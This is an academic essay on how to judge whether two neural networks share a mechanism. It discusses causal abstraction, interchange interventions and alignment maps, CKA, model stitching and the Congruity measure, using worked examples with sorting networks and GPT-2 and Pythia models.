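A standard can also be so loose that every success counts as a shared capacity. A calculator and a schoolchild both produce correct sums, and so does the horse Clever Hans when he can see a questioner who knows the answer. If producing correct sums is enough for all three to share a capacity, examining how each one works can never change that judgment.

Polger and Shapiro hold that it begs the question to assume that a machine with a mind like ours would have processing units relevantly different from our brains. Levin replies that if electronic circuits can count as relevantly similar to brains, the standard for similarity is very liberal. A case that Polger and Shapiro would call one kind of mechanism might then be better described as one capacity with two realizers.

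Experiments on a network's internals can also wrongly suggest that it uses a human strategy. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature or circuit from a network even though it contributes little to what the network does. If a human strategy is described vaguely enough, someone looking for it may find something that fits the description and overlook the parts that produce the network's behavior.

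Both dangers are easier to avoid if we separate the question of how competent two systems are from the question of whether they share a mechanism. The sorter and the box-ticker, for example, are equally general but work differently.

### Choosing the grain by purpose

Francken and colleagues favour what they call principled pluralism. Legitimate kinds have to fit the causal structure of the world, but there are many correct ways to describe that structure, and we choose among them according to our purpose. In medicine, for instance, people with the same symptoms may have the same underlying disease process, brought on by different causes. A doctor treating them can group them by the process, while someone trying to prevent new cases needs to separate the causes.

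Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, doubts that mechanisms can objectively settle scientists' disagreements about kinds if convention helps to decide which mechanisms are of the same type. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, argue that Khalidi's looser theory, which replaces mechanisms with causal networks, also depends on human interests.

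Even when the answer depends on what we choose to predict, it can still be definite, because our choice doesn't change how the mechanisms behave. For example, one sorter repeatedly takes out the smallest remaining entry. Another takes the entries in the order they come and inserts each among those already placed, comparing it with the largest of them first and working down. For a list of ten that is already in order, the first sorter makes 45 comparisons and the second makes nine, so anyone predicting how long they take on such lists has to treat them as different kinds. But if each develops a fault that skips the last check, both wrongly accept [1,2,2] and still reject [1,1,2], so they are the same kind of mechanism for predicting those mistakes.

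The purpose has to be quite specific. "Predicting delays" isn't enough, because both sorters make 45 comparisons on a list of ten in reverse order. We have to say which inputs and interventions we care about and how large an error we can tolerate.

Setting a tolerance for differences may not sort systems into separate kinds. Suppose three devices take 100, 104 and 108 milliseconds to do the same task, and two devices match if their times differ by at most five milliseconds. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. Although each comparison has a definite result, someone still has to choose a cut-off or a standard device to sort the three into kinds.

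The number of purposes a category serves also matters. Onishi and Serpico warn against treating every category that depends on our interests as equally natural just because it tracks some causal feature. Hans and a schoolchild belong in different categories whether we want to predict their answers to a hidden questioner, teach them harder sums or explain their mistakes. The two sorters belong in different categories for only some purposes, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on the purpose.

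## Causal abstraction as a test of whether two systems run the same algorithm

Causal abstraction provides a way to test whether two networks are alike at a chosen level of detail. An experimenter writes down an algorithm at that level, works out how its answer would change if one of its intermediate results were different, and makes the matching change inside the network. If the network's answer changes in the same way as the algorithm's for all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Two networks with the same causal abstraction run the same algorithm at that level of detail, even if they differ in other ways.

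### Algorithms as causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats a claim about what a system computes as a claim about causes. It therefore describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so we can run the model by setting the inputs and working forward. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a fixed value. We then recompute the variables that depend on it, and the rest keep their values.

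For lists of three numbers, the sorter's causal model has one input for each entry. Its intermediate variables are the three slots of the sorted list, and its answer is yes if the slots hold 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The box-ticker has the same inputs, but its intermediate variables are three flags: "1 is present", "2 is present" and "3 is present". Its answer is yes if all three are true.

### A swap worked by hand

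An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had on a different input, the source.

The base input is [2,3,3] and the source input is [1,2,3]. Without intervention, both procedures output no on the base and yes on the source. The sorter's slots hold 2, 3, 3 on the base and 1, 2, 3 on the source. The box-ticker's flags for 2 and 3 are true on the base, and all three flags are true on the source. The table shows what happens on the base when we replace one slot or flag at a time with its value from the source.

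| Value replaced | Sorter's slots afterwards | Sorter's answer | Box-ticker's true flags afterwards | Box-ticker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot, or flag for 1 | 1, 3, 3 | no | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| Second slot, or flag for 2 | 2, 2, 3 | no | 2, 3 | no |
| Third slot, or flag for 3 | 2, 3, 3 | no | 2, 3 | no |

Two of the sorter's slots are wrong, so no single replacement changes its answer, though replacing the first and second slots together does. The box-ticker has only one false flag, so a single replacement can change its answer. The two procedures agree on all 27 lists, but this experiment on their intermediate values distinguishes them.

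After the first replacement, the flag "1 is present" is true although the list [2,3,3] contains no 1, so the box-ticker gives a wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get the property wrong, as the flag does here.

### Alignment maps

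The experimenter needs an alignment map, a rule specifying which parts or directions of the trained network correspond to which variables of the algorithm. This is necessary because the network's parts are not labeled with variable names such as "slot one".

The simplest kind of map gives each variable its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology in which the participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues wrote a network by hand in which the objects are numbers. For the first pair, one hidden unit subtracts the second number from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second. Each outputs its result if it is positive and 0 otherwise,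 so both output 0 if the numbers match, and exactly one output is positive if they don't. The map therefore assigns both units to the variable "the first pair matches" and gives it the value "yes" when their outputs are equal.

But trained networks usually spread the information about one variable over many units, and each unit carries information about several variables. In a 2024 paper, Atticus Geiger and co-authors studied a network trained on this task and couldn't find groups of units that fitted the algorithm. They found a fit after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of a set of units.

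More generally, an alignment map can use any invertible function to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, then assign a group of those coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm abstracts the system under some such map.

### Swaps in a network and how to score them

Suppose we think that a network for checking permutations ticks boxes, and we have a map for one of its layers. To replace "1 is present" in the base [2,3,3] with its value from the source [1,2,3], we would do the following:

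1. Run the network on the source as far as the chosen layer, translate the activations, and copy the coordinates for "1 is present".
2. Run the network on the base as far as the same layer, and translate those activations too.
3. Overwrite the base's coordinates for "1 is present" with the copied ones, leaving the others alone.
4. Translate the result back into ordinary activations and let the remaining layers run.
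5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, which here is yes.

The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of inputs and for each variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Researchers usually find the map by training it to bring the network's answers after a swap closer to the algorithm's, and then score it on pairs held out of training.

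A score well above zero may be only weak evidence that two systems run the same algorithm. Suppose a network uses three flags to tick off the numbers it finds, but we mistake them for the sorter's three slots. With [2,3,3] as the base and [1,2,3] as the source, the sorter gives no for all three swaps, while the network outputs yes, no, no. If we exchange base and source, the sorter gives no, no, yes, and the network outputs no, yes, yes. The sorter matches the network on four of the six swaps, even though it is the wrong algorithm.

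With randomly chosen lists of ten numbers, both algorithms predict "no" after nearly every swap, so a network that always answers "no" would get a high score on either. As in a test of behaviour, an experimenter has to choose pairs for which the two algorithms predict different answers.

A swap can also change the output as the algorithm predicts by activating a dormant pathway, one that has no effect on the network's output for ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues have shown that changing activations along some directions can do this.

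### When two networks share an algorithm

By this criterion, two networks run the same algorithm if the same high-level causal model abstracts both. Each network can have its own alignment map, so they needn't have the same number of units or layers. The two sorting networks described earlier follow the same steps, but one has a single attention head and the other has two heads that each do the whole job. The map for the second network can assign the outputs of both heads to each slot, so the swap replaces both copies at once. Sun and Toneva used the same idea when they trained networks to match their hand-written transformers, requiring the new networks to respond to swaps as the originals did.

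The criterion does not specify which high-level model to use. Selection sort, which repeatedly takes out the smallest remaining entry, and insertion sort, which inserts each entry among those already placed, both produce a sorted list, so the three-slot model abstracts both. If we add a variable for the partly sorted list after each step, the model fits only one of them, because after two steps selection sort has the two smallest entries in order and insertion sort has the first two entries of the original list in order.

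At the other extreme, a model with only an input and an answer, and no intermediate variables, abstracts every system that gives the right answers. Sun and Toneva prove from this that if "the same algorithm" means only that some shared abstraction exists, it means no more than giving the same outputs. Researchers who claim that two networks share an algorithm must therefore specify its intermediate variables.

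### Any network, any algorithm

Naming the variables is not enough if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task abstracts any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with pieces of text or digital images.
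2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those whose replacement values come from earlier interchange interventions.

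In rough outline, suppose we want to show that a network for checking permutations is a sorter. Each list produces a distinct pattern of activations, so we can define a map that labels each pattern with the sorted version of its list. We then swap one slot in the labels, and the map has to turn the altered labels back into activations. We are free to choose which activations. Since some pattern leads to yes and some pattern leads to no, we can choose one that makes the network give the sorter's answer. The map therefore passes the test for sorting, even if the network has never sorted anything.

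The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. Consider an idealised box-ticker that keeps only its three flags once it has read the list. The lists [1,2,2] and [1,1,2] leave it in the same state. If we replace the sorter's third slot with a 3, [1,2,2] becomes [1,2,3] and the answer is yes, while [1,1,2] becomes [1,1,3] and the answer is no. No map can make one state give both answers, so sorting does not abstract this device at that stage. A real network that ticks boxes would probably keep at least a faint trace of the original list alongside the flags, and a complicated enough map could exploit it. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore numerical rounding.

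Geiger and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical system for the task with two pairs of objects. The system has two intermediate parts. One holds whether the first pair matches, and the other holds the final answer, which the system works out from all four objects in a single step. No part holds whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it from these two values. If the answer is yes, the second pair matches only if the first does, and if the answer is no, exactly one pair matches. We can therefore relabel the two values as whether each pair matches, and because this relabelling is reversible, the algorithm that compares each pair separately is an abstraction of the system.

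The corresponding interventions are strange, though. To set "the first pair match" to yes without disturbing "the second pair match", we would have to hold one part at yes and give the other part a new rule, so that it indicates only whether the second pair match. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that such a system doesn't really run the algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't support that intuition unless we restrict the maps.

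### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps using small neural networks that can run in reverse. They began with a two-pair version of the task, in which each object is a list of four numbers. The network that performed the task had three layers, a hidden size of 16, and over 99 per cent accuracy.

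When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the score for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell sharply in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network makes the comparisons early and then no longer keeps their results separate. With the more complicated maps, however, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated maps also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. The score for one algorithm, which copies the first object before working out the answer, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

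They then tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on indirect object identification. For example, given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A (so the answer is B) or A, B, B (so the answer is A).

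Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned to do this. But complicated maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to models of all sizes when their weights were still random. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complicated map scored almost perfectly at every stage from the start. The untrained models could not do the task, so the high scores must be largely due to the maps. Two networks could therefore pass the test for the same algorithm because the experimenter had used maps to fit it to both.

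### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have raised a similar worry. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if a physical system implements a program whenever we can match its states to the program's states, then an ordinary object such as a rock implements every program of a certain simple type. John Searle made a similar claim about a wall in 1992.

Suppose the program adds 23 and 34. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. We can label one state "has received 23", the next "has received 34" and the next "gives 57". The labels fit only because we chose them afterwards, and nothing about the rock determines what it would have given for 24 instead of 23. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a real implementation must have parts whose causal relations mirror the program's, including for inputs it never receives, and the rock fails this requirement.

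Causal abstraction includes this requirement because it works by checking what would happen if an intermediate value were different. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument. The reply that seemed to refute Putnam and Searle does not refute this version.

The new argument is narrower in another respect. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so it doesn't apply to rocks, which don't sort lists or give answers. It implies that unrestricted maps can't distinguish between algorithms for a task in networks that do the task and meet the other assumptions. The result therefore still matters to someone comparing two successful networks.

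### Circuits and interpretations in very small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many explanations for each network even without complicated maps. They assigned variables to whole units, without translating the activations first. They were asking whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the criteria in use allow only one.

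They trained tiny networks on logical functions. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one input is true. One algorithm for this can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another can check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first", and accept either. If both inputs are true, the first algorithm's checks return a yes and a no, while the second's both return no.

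Méloux and colleagues compared two strategies for explaining networks. In the first, "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. The team tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still gave the right answers. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then searched for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fit the unit's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543.

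The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm, looks for units that could hold its variables, and uses interchange interventions to score each candidate alignment between variables and units. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network. They found 159 alignments with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

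Only some of this matters for comparing systems. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of a network or propose different algorithms. The first kind matters little here, because the criterion for a shared algorithm requires only one good map for each network. Many circuits may also differ only in whether they include a redundant connection.

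The second kind is serious because it can prevent us from sorting networks into groups by whether they share an algorithm. The network above passes the test for two different algorithms. Suppose a second network passes only for the first algorithm and a third passes only for the second. The first network then shares an algorithm with each of the other two, but they share none with each other.

The number of explanations may be partly due to the task, since "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs on which an interpretation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly from one function to four, with no clear change after that. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) varied the design and training of similar networks and found that larger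 hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections, or to keep its units' roles distinct, were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway surrounded by more and more redundant circuits. This fits Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The redundancy also suggests that counting circuits can overstate the number of different mechanisms. But both studies used small networks and logical functions, so we can't infer from them how many algorithms would fit a language model doing a difficult task.

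### Restricting the maps to linear ones

A linear map can rotate or stretch the space of activations but can't bend it, so it has much less freedom than a nonlinear map to add an algorithm that the network lacks. With 16 units, for example, a rotation has only 120 adjustable numbers. Another reason to use linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of earlier activations, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction.

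The results for the largest Pythia model support restricting the maps to linear ones. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own success during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so part of the score may come from the map itself, even when it is linear.

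A linear test can miss a variable that is present. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activity and its place in the sequence in the pattern's size. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. If another network stored the two positions in separate directions but used them in the same way, a linear test would wrongly report that only that network has a variable for each position.

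Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form, so the restriction may be reasonable for those models. But it doesn't rule out the several explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because their maps didn't even rotate the activations.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has only memorised how to get the right answers should fail when the inputs change. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with Juana and Kristi. They fitted the map to sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with entirely different names. But their maps did generalise to ordinary held-out examples, so testing on those isn't demanding enough.

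Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this reply. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by judging whether the items in each pair match and then comparing the two judgements, she should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An explanation that predicts this is worth more than one that only fits the cases we started with. There is some evidence that variables found in real models support such predictions. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that variables they had located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, for instance, the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

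The new inputs must differ from those used to fit the map in ways that the algorithm ignores. In the task with names, the variable records only their order, so changing the names should make no difference. For a box-ticker, however, it would be unfair to fit the map to lists without a 7 and test it on lists with one, because the flag "7 is present" may have its own direction in the network, which can't be found from lists without a 7. A fairer test would fit the map to lists in which repeated entries are adjacent and test it on lists in which they are far apart, since neither sorting nor ticking boxes depends on where the repeats are.

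Of the proposed restrictions, this one is the most directly relevant to what we want from a shared algorithm, which is that findings about one network hold for the other. It can still leave more than one candidate algorithm if several also make the same predictions for the new inputs.

### Preferring simple explanations

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation that fits would work for circuits. In their networks, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they ask why we should reject a quite different account of a network just because it involves one more unit.

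Simplicity is more useful as a check on the map. Early in training, only the most complicated maps fitted the algorithm to the largest Pythia model, but later much simpler non-linear maps also fitted it perfectly. A researcher could therefore report how complicated a map must be to succeed, and compare this with the result for an untrained network of the same design. If the trained network needs a far simpler map, training has probably put some of the algorithm into it. But Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers never settled the same dispute over probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network's activations.

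Geiger and colleagues offer a reason to expect networks to learn simple algorithms. People and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions that generalise, so a compact description of a task may resemble the solution that a good learner finds. This makes a simple algorithm more probable before we test it, but the network could still have learned a more roundabout one.

### Accepting several explanations

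The last option is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control its behavior. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and predict the same results.

Geiger and colleagues observe that the proof by Sutter and colleagues gives a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of any algorithm we choose, and that many philosophers want a causal explanation to provide this kind of control. They are inclined to say that abstraction under some map is sufficient for implementing an algorithm, if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But they add that the recipe may be too complicated to carry out, and that we usually want to know about behaviour we haven't observed,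 which not every map can explain.

If every map were accepted, each network that solves the task and meets the assumptions of the theorem would implement every algorithm for it that fits. Saying that two such networks run the same algorithm would again tell us only that both succeed. A pluralist can avoid this by fixing the permitted maps and the range of inputs beforehand, then asking whether the two networks pass and fail for the same algorithms. The networks that pass for only one way of computing "exclusive or" would then differ from the network that passes for both. Listing candidate algorithms is hard for anything more complicated than a logical function, which is one reason Sun and Toneva compare networks without first saying what algorithm either of them runs.

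## Measures that compare two networks directly

Researchers can also compare two networks without proposing an algorithm for either. They can compare the networks' activations on the same inputs, connect part of one network to part of the other, or, for some designs, compare the weights. Each measure deliberately ignores certain differences, so a high score is evidence of a shared mechanism only if those differences don't matter to the mechanism.

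### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing activations unit by unit rarely works, because two networks may have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit in one may not have the same function as the fifth unit in the other. Measures of representational similarity instead compare how each network's responses to different inputs relate to each other. For example, if one network responds to [1,2,2] and [1,1,2] in nearly the same way, they test whether the other network does too.

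Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a widely used measure of this kind, centred kernel alignment or CKA. The experimenter runs both networks on the same inputs and records the activations of one layer from each. The table X has a row for each input and a column for each unit of the first network's layer, and Y is the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the experimenter computes linear CKA as

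CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

To get each entry of XᵀY, we take one unit from each network, multiply their activations on each input, and add up the products. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top of the fraction is therefore large when units in the two layers vary together, and the bottom corrects for how strongly each layer varies. For each network, we can also make a table of the similarity between its responses to each pair of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables once they are centred, and that it runs from 0 to 1.

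The CKA score stays the same if we rotate a layer's activations or multiply them all by the same number. It changes if we stretch some directions more than others, while older measures based on canonical correlation ignore such stretching. Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on networks with the same design but different random starting weights, where a good measure should pair each layer with its counterpart. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA did this and the older measures didn't.

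But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose two networks have two units each, and we try four inputs. In both networks the first unit's activations are 10, 10, −10 and −10, and later layers ignore it. The second unit determines the answer. Its activations are 1, −1, 1, −1 in one network and 1, −1, −1, 1 in the other. XᵀX and YᵀY then each contain a 400, a 4 and two zeros, while XᵀY contains a 400 and three zeros, so

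CKA = 400² / (400² + 4²) = 0.9999.

The networks give different answers on two of the four inputs, but their CKA score is almost perfect because the pattern that dominates the score has no effect on either network's answer. Two networks can therefore have activations with similar geometry but use them differently to produce their answers. Calculating CKA doesn't involve intervening on the activations, so it can't show which patterns affect a network's answers.

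Two networks that hold the same information can also get a low CKA score. Suppose both hold the patterns 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, −1, 1, −1, but one network holds the first at ten times the strength of the second, and the other does the reverse. Their CKA is then 0.02, although multiplying each unit by a constant would turn one network's activations into the other's. Yamins and Nayebi prove that CKA can be low even when a linear formula converts one network's activations exactly into the other's, because scaling or duplicating units changes how much each pattern counts. Once they remove the differences in scaling and duplication, the score is perfect.

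*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a four-neuron code with one free angle. Two versions of this code, with angles of 0 and 45 degrees, have a CKA of only 0.82. A researcher who did not know that they were versions of the same code might well report a moderate difference in representation.

With few inputs, the usual way of estimating CKA gives scores that are too high, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. A corrected version removes this inflation, so that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be fully unbiased. This is compatible with the correction, because CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is usually still biased. They propose a related distance that does have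 an unbiased estimator. Better estimators measure the geometry more accurately, but they don't show whether the network uses it.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who proposed in 2015 to measure how usable one network's representation is to the later layers of another. The procedure is as follows:

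1. Run the first network on an input, as far as a chosen layer.
2. Pass the activations through a small trainable map, the stitching layer.
3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the second network.
4. Train only the map, leaving both networks as they are, and measure how well the combined network does the task.

Stitching does not detect any difference that the map can undo. A linear map, for example, can undo the difference between two networks that store the same facts along different directions.

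In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched together networks that had the same architecture but differed in their random seed or training. Networks trained in similar ways could often be stitched together with hardly any loss of accuracy, which suggested that they had learned similar things.

Stitching can work perfectly in both directions between two different algorithms, as the sorter and the box-ticker from the permutation task show. A map from the sorter's three slots to the box-ticker's final check only has to tick a box for each number that appears in a slot, and the combined device is always right. In the other direction, the map has to turn ticks into slots. It can't recover the sorted list, since [1,2,2] and [1,1,2] leave the same ticks, but it doesn't have to. It can output 1, 2, 3 when every box has a tick and 1,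 1, 1 otherwise, and the sorter's final check will always give the right answer.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the same point about trained networks. A map can succeed by producing only a small set of activations that are sufficient for the behaviour, without reproducing the natural variety in the second network's activations. Success therefore doesn't show that the two networks do the task in the same way.

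In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and then networks trained for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data. They also successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or photographs. If each cluster corresponds to one class, the stitching map can send every point in the cluster to an activation that makes the second network output that class, so the noise contributes only a label.

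A map can also exploit information that neither network learned to use. Suppose every picture of a cat in the stitching data has a red border. The first network may pass the colour along even though it never relied on borders, and the map can translate "red" into an activation that means "cat" to the second network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that every standard version of stitching it tested could learn such shortcuts, though some more than others. The paper attributes this to standard stitching ignoring the networks' invariances, which are the changes in an input that make no difference to a network. A version that accounts for them substantially reduced the use of shortcuts and could distinguish networks that relied on different cues.

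Another remedy is to train the map to reproduce the second network's own activations instead of the right answers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports earlier findings that maps trained for task accuracy can produce activations unlike any the second network normally has, and that matching activations is often more reliable for comparing representations. The paper also reports that, with suitable training, large vision models could be stitched together reliably and the combined models did better than the baselines. It interprets the improvement as a sign that the models hold complementary knowledge. If so, two networks can be easy to stitch partly because each has knowledge the other lacks.

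Under this stricter training, a map can still turn the sorter's slots into the box-ticker's ticks, but no map can any longer turn the ticks into the right slots. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that stitching between trained networks often works better in one direction than the other, and concluded that one successful stitch can't establish similarity. It also found that two networks can look far apart when the map may only rotate activations, but nearly identical when it may also stretch and shift them. A stitching score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which maps were allowed.

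Stitching is also more informative when the task is more demanding. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) stitched together models that predict what will happen next in a simple environment, such as a maze, and used the combined model to plan. Errors compound over many steps, so a stitching map that gets a single step roughly right isn't enough. Pairs of models that were both good planners often kept most of their performance after stitching. This is better evidence that the models share information about how the maze works than a single right answer would be, but they could still use that information in different ways.

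### How Congruity defines and estimates sameness

Sun and Toneva propose a measure, congruity, that compares whole families of networks. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can fit one network, so comparing a single explanation of each network would be arbitrary. Sun and Toneva call a proposed algorithm with specified intermediate variables an interpretation, and any network it fits an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

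To allow for degrees of equivalence, they define the distance between two interpretations as the distance between their sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other set. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if the distance between them is below a chosen threshold. As with causal abstraction, the definition means little unless the researcher restricts the alignment maps.

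Nobody can list all the implementations of an unknown algorithm, so Congruity samples them. A trained network usually has components that make no difference to its behaviour on the task. Changing those components gives a variant that still does the task and, Sun and Toneva argue, has the same interpretation. To compare networks A and B, the algorithm does the following:

1. Make two variants of A and two variants of B.
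2. Take one variant of A. If its activations are at least as close to those of the other A variant as to those of a B variant, add a point.
3. Take one variant of B. If its activations are at least as close to those of the other B variant as to those of an A variant, add a point.
4. Repeat this n times, call the total number of points s, and return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B have the same implementations, an A variant is equally likely to be closer to a B variant or to another A variant. Each of the two comparisons then adds a point half the time, so s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If the variant from the same model is closer 90 per cent of the time in each comparison, s/n is 1.8 and the score is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If it is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

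Because the formula adds the two comparisons, it can give a perfect score to networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the A variants all lie close together and the B variants are scattered around them in many directions, so that each B variant is closer to the A variants than to other B variants. Then only the comparison from A's side adds a point, and it does so every time, so s/n and the score both equal 1. Reporting the two frequencies separately would reveal the problem.

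Sun and Toneva measure how close two variants are by finding the best linear map from each variant's activations to the other's and taking the larger of the two errors. The maps may not lengthen any pattern of activity. Without this limit, a linear map could usually fit any pair of networks perfectly with so few inputs, since there are only 200 sentences and many hundreds of units.

### Tests of Congruity

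The permutation task has known answers, because each of the 600 networks follows one of the six hand-written procedures. Four of the procedures sort the list and then check it in different ways. For example, one checks whether neighbouring entries all differ by the same amount, and another checks whether odd and even entries alternate. The other two look for repeats, which Sun and Toneva call counting. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. If both comparisons favour a network's own group equally often, a score of 0.43 means they do so about 79 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.01 means they do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

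Networks within each group varied widely in size, so size can't explain this result. The result is good evidence that Congruity can detect a difference in algorithm that doesn't show up in the networks' accuracy. The scores were also high when Sun and Toneva compared a procedure with itself, but this is weaker evidence, because two samples from the same group of networks should be hard to tell apart whatever property the measure responds to.

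The next test used GPT-2 and Pythia language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, as in the example of Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by giving the attention heads outside the circuit the outputs they would have had if the two names had been swapped. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

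These numbers agree with the earlier studies but aren't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used those studies to choose which heads to change. The two families also differ in training text and design, which might separate their activations even if both used the same circuit. The permutation experiment is stronger in this respect because each of its groups contains many designs.

Two pairs of models didn't fit the pattern. Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small scored higher than other pairs from different families. Sun and Toneva say the reason is unclear. They suggest, but don't test, that the models' "name-mover" heads, the attention heads that copy a name to the output, may be subtly similar. These exceptions matter because Sun and Toneva propose interpreting Pythia-160M as a substitute for the much larger Pythia-2.8B. If the small model also resembles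 a model with a different circuit, a high score is less reliable evidence that the substitution is valid.

Sun and Toneva also used the measure to compare two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word or symbol. The score was 0.48 over all symbols. It was higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend largely on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. This pattern fits the idea that predicting a full stop uses some of the same processing as identifying a noun, though they present it only as a first step.

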